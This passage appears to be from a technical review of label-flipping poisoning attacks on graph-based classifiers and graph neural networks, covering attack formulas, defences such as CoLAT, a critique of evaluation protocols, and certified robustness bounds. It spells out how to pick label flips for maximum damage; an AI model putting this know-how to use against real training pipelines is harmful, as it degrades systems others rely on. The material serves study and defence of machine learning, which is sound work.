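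In regression, the attacker can change every label, as long as the vector of changes $\delta$ has length at most $d$. The attack moves the clean predictions $h$ by $M\delta$. This move is largest when $\delta$ is the right singular vector of $M$ with the largest singular value, scaled to length $d$. Standard software can compute this vector. In the six-node graph, the vector is about $(0.94, 0.24, 0.24)$, so most of the change goes to A.

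An attacker who knows the true values must also account for the model's existing errors. The problem is then non-convex, but Liu and colleagues prove that a gradient method still finds the best solution. It starts with a small change in the direction that raises the error fastest, follows the gradient until the change reaches length $d$, and then searches among changes of exactly that length. The proof leaves out one special case, which the attacker can avoid by adding a little random noise.

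On cadata, a Californian housing dataset with prices scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a change of length 3 to the label vector raised the root-mean-square error from 0.2 to 0.3. The vector of true labels had a length of about 37, so the change was about 8 per cent of that length.

### Greedy and probabilistic flips

Classification is harder because the attacker must either flip a label completely or leave it alone. Liu and colleagues offer two approximate solvers. The greedy one adds one flip at a time, like Paudice and colleagues' attack, but it needs no retraining because the attacker can test a flip by only adding a multiple of one column of $M$ to the scores.

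Like that attack, it can miss flips that work only together. Suppose 100 unlabelled nodes each get a score equal to the average label of the same three labelled nodes, all labelled $+1$. One flip lowers the scores from 1 to 1/3 and changes no prediction, but a second lowers them to −1/3 and changes all 100. If some other flip changes even a single prediction, the greedy solver will choose that one first.

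The probabilistic solver instead gives each label a probability $\alpha_i$ of being flipped, and maximises the expected damage over random draws. To get a gradient, it replaces the sign function with $\tanh$, a smooth curve from −1 to 1, and each yes-or-no draw with a random number between −1 and 1 that varies smoothly with $\alpha_i$. A penalty on the squared probabilities replaces the budget during the search, and the attacker then flips the $L$ labels with the highest probabilities. The method is a relaxation, like those in ALFA and ALFA-CR. Because other labels also flip at random during the search, a flip that helps only in combination with others still shows some benefit.

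On images of the digits 1 and 7, Liu and colleagues reported that a handful of flips reduced the accuracy of label propagation to that of guessing. Their abstract gives two flips among 50 labels in a set of 50,000 images, while the experiments section gives three flips and 26,014 images, with an initial accuracy of 98.46 per cent. With 1,000 labels, five flips were enough. The news articles in rcv1 took about 30 flips out of 1,000 labels, and on this data set the probabilistic solver beat the greedy one when more flips were allowed. Flipping random labels did much less damage, as did flipping the labels of the nodes with the most links or the highest PageRank, a measure of how central a node is.

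Such a collapse may occur because many scores lie close together when there are few labels, so a few flips can push nearly all of them across zero. The classifier would then assign almost every image to one class and be right about half the time.

The attacker also doesn't need to know everything about the victim. Using the model's own predictions in place of the true labels led to the same flips in every classification test but one. This is unsurprising for the digits, because nearly all the predictions were right. On the housing data, an attacker who assumed one eighth of the correct $\gamma$ still raised the error to 0.218, compared with 0.223 for one who knew the correct value. Assuming too large a $\gamma$ was worse for the attacker, because the links became so weak that label changes hardly spread.

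A follow-up paper, *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020), proposes another label attack on the same kind of learner. This attack requires less computation and uses only common matrix operations.

### LafAK, a graph network in closed form, 2020

A GNN also has weights to train, and no simple formula captures how changing the labels changes those weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2020) were the first to study chosen label flips against GNNs, in *Adversarial label-flipping attack and defense for graph neural networks*. In a Chinese-language summary, *图神经网络的对抗标签翻转攻击与防御* (2021), lead author Mengmei Zhang explains that a GNN often passes information only between nearby nodes, which might limit the damage from flipped labels, but that it is also a deep network and can easily overfit them.

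Their attack, LafAK, simplifies the GCN until its trained weights have an exact formula. An ordinary two-layer GCN computes

$$\text{softmax}\bigl(\hat{A}\,\text{ReLU}(\hat{A} X \Theta_1)\,\Theta_2\bigr),$$

where $X$ holds the nodes' features, $\hat{A}$ combines each node with its neighbours, and $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ are the weights. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. LafAK removes the ReLU, so the two layers collapse into one. What remains is a linear classifier on $H = \hat{A}^2 X$, the features after two rounds of mixing with the neighbours.

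Training this classifier with the usual loss still has no closed-form solution, so LafAK uses a squared loss instead. With a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the solution is

$$w = (H_l^\top H_l + \lambda I)^{-1} H_l^\top z,$$

and the scores of the unlabelled nodes are

$$s_u = H_u w = \bigl[\, H_u (H_l^\top H_l + \lambda I)^{-1} H_l^\top \,\bigr]\, z.$$

The matrix in brackets does not depend on the labels, so the bilevel problem becomes the same kind of problem as in label propagation. The matrix also depends on the features, so a false label can affect distant nodes if their features, after mixing, are similar to those of the mislabelled node.

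LafAK chooses the flips much as the probabilistic solver of 2019 does. It assigns each label a flip probability, replaces the jump from a right prediction to a wrong one with a steep smooth curve, and then flips the $L$ labels with the highest flip probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that used the label propagation matrix and another that used squared error instead of the smoothed error count. LafAK did more damage than either.

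They tested LafAK on four data sets, including PubMed and Polblogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs, 40 of them labelled by party. On Polblogs, flipping four labels reduced accuracy by about 29 per cent, compared with an average of 2.51 per cent for four random flips. The flips also worked against two other kinds of GNN, GIN and GAT. The results changed little when the attacker had to use a GCN's predictions in place of the unknown labels.

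LafAK handles only two classes. On a graph with more, it flips labels between the two most common, so it cannot flip more labels than those two classes contain.

### A defence based on communities

The attack hardly changed the GCN's accuracy on the training labels, but it widened the gap between training and validation accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network memorises the false labels. ALFA likewise left an SVM's training accuracy fairly high.

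To discourage memorisation, they give the network a second task that doesn't use the class labels:

1. Use an existing method, such as DeepWalk, to turn each node into a list of numbers, so that nodes close together in the graph get similar lists.
2. Sort the nodes into groups, called communities, with a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Train the GCN to predict each node's class and its community at the same time. The lower layers serve both tasks, and the upper layers are separate.

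The training loss is the usual classification loss plus a constant times the loss for predicting communities. If memorising a false label distorts the shared layers, the network may predict communities less well, which increases the second term. The attacker cannot alter the communities by flipping labels, but the second term helps only if communities and classes roughly coincide.

Zhang and colleagues reported substantial improvements on their data sets, though smaller ones on PubMed, which they attributed to its weaker community structure. The method of Paudice and colleagues, which corrects labels by a vote of the nearest neighbours, failed to stop LafAK. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this method needs far more labelled points than a typical graph has.

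The community defence did badly in a later test. Bissessur and colleagues ran LafAK against a GCN at four budgets on each of three citation graphs. In nine of the twelve cases, the GCN was less accurate with the defence than without it, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The three cases where it helped were all on PubMed, where Zhang and colleagues had found the smallest benefit. The table shows the accuracy at two of the budgets, along with that of CoLAT, Bissessur and colleagues' own defence:

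| Data set | Labels flipped | No defence | Community defence | CoLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | none | 82.7% | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| Cora-ML | 10% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Cora-ML | 30% | 52.0% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| Citeseer | none | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.2% |
| Citeseer | 10% | 64.8% | 59.3% | 73.2% |
| Citeseer | 30% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| PubMed | none | 79.4% | 78.8% | 81.7% |
| PubMed | 10% | 67.9% | 72.3% | 80.9% |
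| PubMed | 30% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 71.4% |

FLORAL trains an SVM against simulated label flips, and CoLAT adapts this idea to graphs. A separate network learns to give linked nodes similar representations if they have the same label and different ones if they don't. In every round, CoLAT finds the labelled nodes that fit worst with their neighbours, changes each one's label to the one that raises the classifier's loss most, and continues training on the changed labels. Some of these changes happen to restore true labels.

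CoLAT had the highest accuracy of the three in every row of the table, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. On PubMed its accuracy was 72.1 per cent with 5 per cent of the labels flipped, the same as with no defence, but 80.9 per cent with 10 per cent flipped. More false labels should not raise accuracy, so the difference probably comes from chance or from which nodes the attack picked. The method also relies on linked nodes having the same class, which is true of most links in these citation graphs but not in every network.

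### Attacking only the propagation, 2022

LafAK still needs a formula for the GCN's weights. Liu, Huang and Yi ignore the weights in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (2022). They choose flips based only on the damage to label propagation, then train GNNs on the poisoned labels. They justify this with a proof from *On the Equivalence of Decoupled Graph Convolution Network and Label Propagation* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

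The proof concerns decoupled GCNs, which process features and links separately. An ordinary neural network first uses node $i$'s own features to compute a probability $p_i(c)$ for each class $c$. The graph then combines these probabilities, using weights $a_{ji}$ that are larger for nodes $i$ close to node $j$. If node $j$ has the label $c$, its training loss is $-\log \sum_i a_{ji}\, p_i(c)$, and the gradient of this loss is

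$$\nabla \Bigl[ -\log \sum_i a_{ji}\, p_i(c) \Bigr] = \sum_i w_{ij}\, \nabla \bigl[ -\log p_i(c) \bigr], \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ji}\, p_i(c)}{\sum_q a_{jq}\, p_q(c)}.$$

The right-hand side is the gradient for training the ordinary network on all the nodes around $j$ as if each had the label $c$. In effect, the known labels first spread through the graph, and the network then trains on the copies.

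For each labelled node, the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. A false label therefore has as much total weight as a true one, and Dong and colleagues conclude that decoupled GCNs are sensitive to label noise. The weight shifts towards nearby nodes that the network already predicts to be in class $c$, which gives some protection. The 2022 attack leaves out this shift and treats the spread of labels as fixed.

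The attacker again wants $Mz$ to be as far as possible from the correct labels $h$ of the unlabelled nodes, or from predictions of them. The paper calls its method the maximum gradient attack:

1. Compute how the squared distance between $Mz$ and $h$ changes with each known label.
2. Select the $L$ labels with the largest gradients.
3. Starting from the true labels, change the selected ones to the class with the highest number.
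4. Repeat from step 1 with the tainted labels. Two rounds are usually enough.

This extends the attack to more than two classes, but crudely, because it treats the class numbers as quantities. Class 6 counts as further from class 1 than class 2 does. On a citation graph, the classes are subjects and their numbers are arbitrary, yet renumbering them would change the attack.

Liu, Huang and Yi tried three versions of $M$. One is computed from the features alone, with the RBF kernel and the 2019 formula. The other two use the graph's links, either by applying $\hat{A}$ a fixed number of times or by a version of PageRank. All three worked about equally well, so Liu, Huang and Yi conclude that an attacker who has the features doesn't need to know the graph. This is plausible for citation graphs, since papers that cite each other tend to use the same words.

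One of the paper's tests raises doubt about how much the choice of nodes matters. The attacker used the same feature-based $M$ to predict the unknown labels and to carry out the attack. Before any flips, $Mz$ equals those predictions exactly, so all the gradients are zero and the attacker has no basis for choosing nodes in the first round. (Rounding the predictions to whole classes would avoid this, but the paper's formula does not include it.) The attack still did about as well as the others, so part of the damage may come from moving so many labels into a single class. The random flips used for comparison went to various other classes, so they don't show how large that part is.

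The experiments used three citation graphs, Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed, and MS Academic, a network of 18,333 co-authors in 15 classes. The attacker could flip up to 50 per cent of the labels on the citation graphs and 30 per cent on MS Academic. The paper shows the losses only as curves. For the GCN, the accuracy axis runs from 80 down to 10 per cent on Cora-ML and Citeseer, and from 80 to 40 on PubMed, which suggests very large losses when the most labels were flipped.

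The paper reports that the attack was as effective as LafAK. The original LafAK did no further damage once it had flipped every label in its two classes, so for a fairer comparison the paper used a version that could flip labels in all classes, again to the highest-numbered one. On rcv1, when attacking label propagation itself, the new attack beat both the greedy and the probabilistic solvers from 2019.

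The same flips damaged GAT and GraphSAGE, another common GNN. APPNP, a decoupled GCN that gathers information from a larger neighbourhood, was the most robust model tested. SGCN, which like LafAK's surrogate has no ReLU between its layers, was more vulnerable than the others despite similar accuracy on clean labels.

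## The 2024 re-test of label attacks on graph neural networks

Researchers tested the graph attacks of 2019 to 2022 under conditions that mostly favoured the attacker. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2023) identified five flaws in these tests, and their longer 2024 paper lists six. Correcting the flaws changed measured performance on Cora-ML by up to 19.37 percentage points. In some settings, the leading attacks did no better than random flips. The group also introduced two new families of attack in the 2024 paper and tested them under the corrected conditions.

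### Six flaws in the earlier tests

Most of the flaws come from a victim who makes poor use of the available labels or doesn't tune the model.

| Earlier practice | Effect on the attack's apparent strength | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set much larger than the training set | mixed | equal sizes |
| No standard deviations | small differences look meaningful | mean and spread over ten splits |
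| Undefended victims only | overstated | include models built to resist false labels |
| Same number of labels in every class | overstated | draw labelled nodes at random |
| Default training settings | overstated | tune on the tainted labels |
| Clean validation labels | understated | let the attacker flip these too |

On Cora-ML, the earlier tests used 140 labels for training and 500 for validation, which the victim uses to choose settings and decide when to stop training. A real defender with 640 labels would train on most of them, so each false label would have less effect. But the large validation set also helps the victim choose good settings, so overall this split could make the attacks look either stronger or weaker than they would be against a real defender. The earlier tests also used undefended victims, with the partial exception of Zhang and colleagues, who tested LafAK against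 their own community defence.

Equal class sizes made the most difference on average. A class with 30 per cent of the nodes would get 20 of Cora-ML's 140 training labels with equal class sizes, but about 42 with random sampling. Flipping 14 of the class's labels would make 70 per cent of them false with equal class sizes and a third with random sampling. This matters for LafAK, which flips labels between the two most common classes. Switching to random sampling weakened the optimised attacks by up to 17 points and affected random flips less.

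Other researchers had chosen the default training settings for clean labels. Lingam and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings on the victim model and recovered much of the lost accuracy, especially at large budgets. Higher learning rates were particularly helpful. Each combination takes 10 to 13 seconds on the three citation graphs with a modern graphics processor, so a real defender has little reason to skip tuning. After tuning, the maximum gradient attack of 2022 did no better than random flips on Cora-ML at budgets of 5 and 15 per cent.

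Clean validation labels made the attacks look weaker because they helped the victim avoid settings that fit the false labels. Assuming that a defender has clean validation labels is also unrealistic, since the defender could train on them. A GCN trained on 20 clean labels per class, and no tainted ones, reached 85.3 per cent accuracy on Cora-ML.

### The corrected protocol and its results

The corrected test works as follows:

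1. Draw the labelled nodes at random. On Cora-ML there are 280, twice the size of the training set.
2. Let the attacker flip up to $L$ of these labels, without knowing which ones the victim will train on.
3. Split the labelled nodes into equal training and validation sets, in ten different ways.
4. Tune the victim's settings on the tainted labels and train it from scratch.
5. Report the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy on all the remaining nodes.

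The main experiments used budgets of 5 to 30 per cent on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. With a 10 per cent budget, the attacker flips 28 labels on Cora-ML, and about 14 of them end up in each training set.

The corrections cut LafAK's damage on Cora-ML by about 9 points, averaged over four kinds of GNN. The next table compares accuracy after three attacks in the old and corrected settings. SGC-BIN and META are two of the new attacks.

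| Labels flipped | LafAK, old | LafAK, corrected | META, old | META, corrected | SGC-BIN, old | SGC-BIN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.4% | 76.4% | 61.8% | 79.8% | 66.8% | 76.6% |
| 10% | 67.3% | 74.0% | 59.5% | 73.4% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| 15% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 58.3% | 65.8% | 53.9% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 63.5% | 50.3% | 61.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

The corrections also change the ranking of the three attacks. META was the strongest at 5 per cent in the old setting but the weakest in the corrected one. The corrected protocol doesn't always favour the defender, however, since it sometimes made LafAK look stronger on Citeseer and PubMed.

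Random flips were also hard to beat on larger problems. On OGBN-ArXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, the attacker could flip 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the training labels. At 5 per cent, accuracy was 66.9 per cent after random flips and 66.7 per cent after the maximum gradient attack. On CoraFull, which has 70 classes, the 2019 label propagation attack did slightly less damage than random flips when the attacker could flip 5 per cent of the labels, but more at 10 per cent and above.

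### An attack that only needs a sort

The first new family of attacks extends LafAK's surrogate, a GCN without the ReLU, to more than two classes. The attacks are named after SGC, another name for this surrogate. Each class has a column in a matrix $Z$, with a 1 for each labelled node in that class and a 0 elsewhere. The scores of the unlabelled nodes are $MZ$, where $M$ is LafAK's matrix, which doesn't depend on the labels.

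The attacker minimises the total score that the unlabelled nodes give to their true classes:

$$\min_{Z} \; \sum_i (MZ)_{i,\,y_i} \qquad \text{with at most } L \text{ flips.}$$

Changing the label of node $j$ from $y_j$ to $c$ changes this sum by

$$\Delta_{j \to c} = \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} M_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{i:\, y_i = y_j} M_{ij}.$$

The $\Delta$ of each flip doesn't depend on any other flip, so the attacker can find the best new class for every labelled node, sort the nodes by $\Delta$, and flip the labels of the $L$ nodes with the most negative values. Lingam and colleagues use this sort when the new classes are fixed in advance. They solve a linear programme when the attacker can choose any class, and prove that its solution never contains fractions, but the sort would give the same answer.

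In the six-node graph that illustrated label propagation, with that method's $M$, flipping A gives $\Delta = -1.77$, flipping C gives $-0.62$, and flipping B gives $+0.62$. The attacker would flip A, which is also the flip that makes all three predictions wrong.

The objective is cruder than LafAK's, which approximates the number of wrong predictions. Lowering a true class's score from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as much as lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3, although only the second can change the prediction. But the attacker can minimise this objective exactly, which in practice worked better than optimising LafAK's approximately.

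### The neural tangent kernel as a surrogate

A second version of the attack uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, the kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_\theta \bigl[ \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x') \bigr],$$

averaged over random starting weights. A training step on $x'$ moves the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x')$, which changes the output at $x$ in proportion to the product in the brackets. The kernel therefore measures how much training on one input affects the prediction for another.

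In an ordinary network, this effect changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. With a squared loss, the network's outputs then follow a linear differential equation, so the attacker can predict the result of training without running it.

In *Analysis of Convolutions, Non-linearity and Depth in Graph Neural Networks*, Sabanayagam, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2022) derived the kernel for GCNs, which has one value for every pair of nodes. They say real networks may not match the kernel's exact accuracy but do follow the same trends. The attack uses each node's row of kernel values in place of its features and then proceeds as before.

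For a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, their formula reduces to twice the dot product of the features that SGC uses. The NTK therefore mainly adds the effect of the ReLU, which may not matter much, since the same paper proves that, for a model of random graphs, GCNs without the ReLU separate the classes about as well as those with it.

### Differentiating through training

The second family, the meta attacks, trains the real GCN instead of a surrogate. The attacker keeps one adjustable score for each labelled node and one for each class it could receive, and repeats these steps:

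1. Use the scores to pick $L$ nodes and a new class for each.
2. Train the GCN on the resulting labels for 15 epochs.
3. Measure how well it classifies the unlabelled nodes.
4. Calculate how each score affected this result by backpropagating through all 15 epochs, and adjust the scores.

The picks in step 1 are all-or-nothing, so they have no useful gradient. The attacker trains on these picks but replaces them with smooth probabilities to calculate the gradient.

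The linear attacks did better on average than the meta attacks, even though adapting an attack to the actual victim usually makes it stronger. Lingam and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of the optimisation. The meta attacks also seem to rely on the default settings, which would explain why META did 18 points less damage at the smallest budget once the victim could tune its settings. A victim that trains for hundreds of epochs at a different learning rate may react differently from one that trains for 15.

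### Why two classes work better than seven

The BIN versions flip labels only between two classes, usually the two most common. An unrestricted attacker could choose the same flips, but the BIN versions were stronger on average.

The unrestricted attack fits its surrogate too closely. Its flips target a model with a squared loss, but GNNs normally use cross-entropy. At a 30 per cent budget on Cora-ML, changing the victim's loss to cross-entropy raised accuracy by 9.9 points under the unrestricted attack but lowered it by 2.2 under the two-class one. Tuning has a similar effect. With 15 per cent of the labels flipped, an untuned GCN was 59.1 per cent accurate under the unrestricted attack and 65.5 per cent under the two-class one, but the two-class attack was stronger after tuning.

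For random flips there is also a simpler reason. If 30 per cent of a class's labels are false and spread evenly over six wrong classes, each wrong class gets only 5 per cent. If they all go to one wrong class, that class gets 30 per cent, which is much closer to the 70 per cent that are still correct. Lingam and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal classifier, using published approximations of its accuracy, but the proof doesn't cover chosen flips.

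### How much stronger the new attacks are

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to about 8 points over the strongest earlier attack, while its experiments section reports up to about 13. On Cora-ML, SGC-BIN beat LafAK by 7.9 points at a 20 per cent budget but did slightly worse than LafAK at 5 per cent. Small budgets are the most realistic, so the practical gain may be smaller than either maximum.

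The paper also overstates its result on OGBN-ArXiv, where it reports that SGC-BIN beat the existing attacks by a significant margin. SGC-BIN was clearly ahead at 5 per cent, where it reduced accuracy to 48.2 per cent, compared with 55.6 for the label propagation attack. At 3 per cent the label propagation attack did more damage, reducing accuracy to 60.6 per cent, compared with 62.2 for SGC-BIN.

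False labels chosen with the SGC surrogate also reduced the accuracy of GCN, GAT and APPNP, as well as models designed to resist false labels. One of these, RTGNN, was supposed to cope with up to 40 per cent false labels, but 10 per cent chosen by the new attacks severely reduced its accuracy. AblationGCN, which has guarantees against altered features but not false labels, fell from 79.2 to 66.3 per cent accuracy on Cora-ML at a 10 per cent budget.

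The attacker needs less knowledge than the main experiments assume. Using a model's predictions in place of the unknown labels made almost no difference to SGC-BIN. An attacker who didn't know the graph and instead linked each node to the 20 nodes with the most similar features still did about as much damage on Cora-ML as LafAK did with the real graph.

The most dramatic result comes from a much smaller test, on 93 nodes of Cora-ML in three classes. The GCN had 19 training labels, 19 validation labels and 55 test nodes. Lingam and colleagues tried every possible single label flip, and the worst one lowered accuracy from 81.3 to 64.4 per cent, averaged over ten splits. That means about nine more of the 55 test nodes were misclassified. A GCN's accuracy varies between training runs even with the same labels, so picking the worst of dozens of results probably overstates the effect of that flip.

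### CoLAT under the new attacks

Bissessur and colleagues tested their 2026 defence, CoLAT, against two of the new attacks as well as LafAK. CoLAT picks its simulated flips with a separate detection network, which gives each node $i$ a vector $e_i$ of length 1. For every link between nodes $i$ and $j$, its training loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 - e_i^\top e_j & \text{if the labels agree,} \\ \max(0,\; e_i^\top e_j - \gamma) & \text{if they differ,} \end{cases}$$

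where $\gamma$ is a margin between 0.3 and 0.7. A node with a false label tends to have a high loss, because its features and neighbours pull it towards one class and its label towards another. In each round, the classifier and the detection network both take a training step on the current labels. CoLAT then averages $\ell_{ij}$ over each labelled node's links and relabels the $k$ nodes with the highest averages.

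The loss needs a label for both nodes in a link, but only about one link in 400 in Cora-ML joins two training nodes. The paper defines labels only for the labelled nodes and doesn't explain how the loss treats unlabelled nodes. The loss may use the classifier's predictions for them.

In one test on Cora-ML with 28 false labels, CoLAT corrected ten, changed seven to another wrong class and flipped 13 correct labels. Accuracy still rose by 12 points. The ten corrections are surprising because CoLAT always changes a label to the class with the lowest predicted probability, which a good classifier would rarely assign to the true class. Correcting labels doesn't seem to be essential, since accuracy rose by about 10 points in another test in which CoLAT corrected none.

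The table compares CoLAT with an undefended GCN and with PI-GNN, a method for handling random label noise that estimates which pairs of nodes share a class. NTK is the two-class version of the kernel attack. SMulti appears to be the SGC attack without the two-class restriction.

| Data set | Attack | Labels flipped | No defence | PI-GNN | CoLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | NTK | 10% | 64.7% | 67.3% | 77.7% |
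| Cora-ML | NTK | 30% | 46.3% | 45.8% | 53.4% |
| Cora-ML | SMulti | 10% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| Cora-ML | SMulti | 30% | 35.6% | 48.9% | 67.4% |
| Citeseer | NTK | 10% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 72.9% |
| Citeseer | NTK | 30% | 33.2% | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| PubMed | NTK | 10% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 77.1% |
| PubMed | NTK | 30% | 35.2% | 45.7% | 76.4% |
| PubMed | SMulti | 10% | 74.3% | 79.8% | 78.4% |

CoLAT did best in most cases. But on Actor, a network where only 22 per cent of links join nodes of the same class, it did slightly worse than no defence under the NTK attack at budgets of 5 to 20 per cent.

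The tests only partly follow the corrected protocol. For the three citation graphs, Bissessur and colleagues use the data splits of Lingam and colleagues and follow their rule that validation labels can also be false. They also compare several defences and report standard deviations, though over five runs instead of ten. But for two co-authorship networks, they return to equal numbers of labels per class, with more validation labels than training labels. Some of CoLAT's largest gains are on one of these networks, Coauthor-CS, where it raised accuracy from 35.2 to 74.9 per cent under the NTK attack at the largest budget.

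A bigger concern is tuning, because Bissessur and colleagues chose each method's settings by validation performance and then fixed them across all experiments, whereas a real defender would tune again on the tainted labels. Early stopping can keep a network from memorising false labels, but they mention it only for CoLAT. The undefended GCN also looks weak. Its accuracy was 35.6 per cent under SMulti at 30 per cent, while an untuned GCN in the 2024 paper had 47.8 per cent under what seems to be the same attack. Part of CoLAT's advantage at high budgets may therefore come from a poor baseline.

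Bissessur and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that no attack in these tests was designed to get past CoLAT. This matters because a defence can be less robust against attacks tailored to it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reviewed 49 papers that propose robust GNNs, attacked one defence of each type with tailored methods, and found that none was as robust as its paper had reported. An attacker trying to get past CoLAT might, for example, flip the labels of several linked nodes to the same wrong class, so that they agree with one another.

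### Label flips on locally private networks

In a locally private graph network, people add random noise to their own features and labels before sending them to the server. The server reduces the noise by averaging over neighbouring nodes. Varun, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether label flips still harm such a model in *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*. Before the privacy noise is added, their attacker gives random wrong labels to the nodes with the most links. At their privacy setting, the standard method of adding noise would itself change about a tenth of the labels on a graph with seven classes, such as Cora.

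The researchers report that accuracy falls roughly in line with the share of flipped labels and conclude that the attack succeeds, but the drop could also come from how they measured accuracy. The attack flips the labels of a share of all the nodes in the graph, which may include the test nodes. If the researchers measured accuracy against the flipped labels, even an undamaged model would seem to get those nodes wrong. Its measured accuracy would be roughly its normal accuracy times the share of labels left unflipped.

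The last column below shows this product, calculated using a normal accuracy of 75.2 per cent on Cora and 72.4 per cent on LastFM, a social network of music listeners. These accuracies come from another test in the same paper with the same settings, in which injected nodes did little damage.

| Data set | Labels flipped | Reported accuracy | Expected if only the test labels suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
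| Cora | 10% | 67.9% | 67.7% |
| Cora | 30% | 52.4% | 52.6% |
| Cora | 50% | 38.3% | 37.6% |
| LastFM | 10% | 65.3% | 65.2% |
| LastFM | 30% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| LastFM | 50% | 36.0% | 36.2% |

The match is close enough to suggest the flips may have done little damage to the models themselves. Retesting the trained models against the true labels would show whether this is true.

The study falls short of the corrected protocol in other ways. Varun and colleagues report no standard deviations and try no optimised attack. They also do not compare their results with flips on random nodes, so it is unclear whether targeting the best-connected nodes made any difference.

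## Proofs of how many flips a classifier can withstand

An attack that changes a prediction with 23 flips proves that the prediction cannot withstand 23. If an attack with 23 flips fails, a better one may still succeed, because almost every attack described so far either tries only some of the possible flips or solves a simplified version of the victim model. Defences that have only survived known attacks may also fail against better ones, and several defences for graph networks turned out to be much weaker once researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

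A certificate is a proof that no set of up to $L$ label flips can change a given prediction, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It applies even if the training labels have already been tampered with. If the certificate covers ten flips and an attacker made at most ten, training on the true labels would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and provably would still get right after up to $L$ flips.

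### Training on deliberately noisy labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual predictions under data poisoning. The defender flips each training label with probability $q$, trains a classifier, and records its prediction for one test input. These predictions are treated as votes over all possible random flips, and the class with the larger share $p$ wins. An attacker who changes a few labels beforehand has little effect on the vote, because the random flips would sometimes have produced the same changes anyway.

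The vote cannot change as long as

$$L \le \frac{\ln\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\bigl(q/(1-q)\bigr)}.$$

With $q = 0.3$ and a winning share of 99.9 per cent, the numerator is −5.52 and the denominator is −0.68, so the prediction withstands eight flips. With $q = 0.1$ and the same share, it is certified to withstand only one. More noise hides the attacker's flips better, but it also makes the classifiers worse and the vote closer.

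Certifying many flips requires an extremely one-sided vote. For 100 flips at $q = 0.3$, the losing class's share must be at most about $10^{-30}$, which no feasible number of training runs could establish. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier with a squared loss, whose output is a fixed weighted sum of the labels, as in LafAK's surrogate. This lets them bound the losing share with a formula, without training on random labels. A slower calculation certifies about twice as many flips as the limit above for the same $p$.

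They tested the method on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Against an ordinary classifier, a simple attack could change more than 99 per cent of the test predictions, using at most 23 label flips for each prediction. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3 per cent at 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50 per cent at 175 flips.

### One flip, one vote

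Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, replaced random noise with a fixed division of the labels:

1. Sort the training images by their pixel values and deal them out into $m$ groups. The labels play no part in this, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot move an image to another group.
2. Learn features from all the images without using any labels.
3. Train one classifier per group on these features and the group's own labels. Fix the random seeds, so that the same labels always give the same classifier.
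4. Let the $m$ classifiers vote.

Each label belongs to one group, so a flip can change at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 700 votes for cat, 201 for dog and 99 for other classes. Every vote that moves from cat to dog narrows the gap by two. Even if 249 flips each move a vote this way, cat still leads by 451 to 450, so the prediction withstands at least 249 flips. In general, the guaranteed number of flips is half the gap between the top two classes, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, one vote is subtracted from the gap before halving.

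Levine and Feizi got these results on CIFAR-10:

| Voters | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Flips at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

No certificate can exceed half the number of voters, and with 50 or 250 voters the typical image's certificate is at or just below that limit. With 1,000 voters, each is trained on only about 50 labels. That is enough because the features come from all 50,000 images. In a version that also defends against altered images, the voters cannot share features, and 1,000 voters were only 44.5 per cent accurate.

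Features learnt without labels can make the labels almost unnecessary. A specialised version of the method classified the digits 1 and 7 with 95.5 per cent accuracy, and every correct prediction withstood 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Since the limit was the same for every image, the labels probably only named two groups that the features had already separated.

Smoothing and partition voting both give lower bounds, which may be far below the real limit. The smoothing formula uses only the classifier's share of the vote, so it has to hold for the most fragile learner with that share. Partition voting assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a voter's prediction, though many voters could withstand several. Both methods also certify only classifiers built for the purpose, so their bounds don't apply to a single SVM or GCN trained on all the labels.

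### A wide network as an SVM

Sabanayagam and colleagues derived the first exact certificate for neural networks against a data-poisoning attack. It finds the true limit on how many label flips a model trained in the usual way on all the labels can withstand, if the network is infinitely wide.

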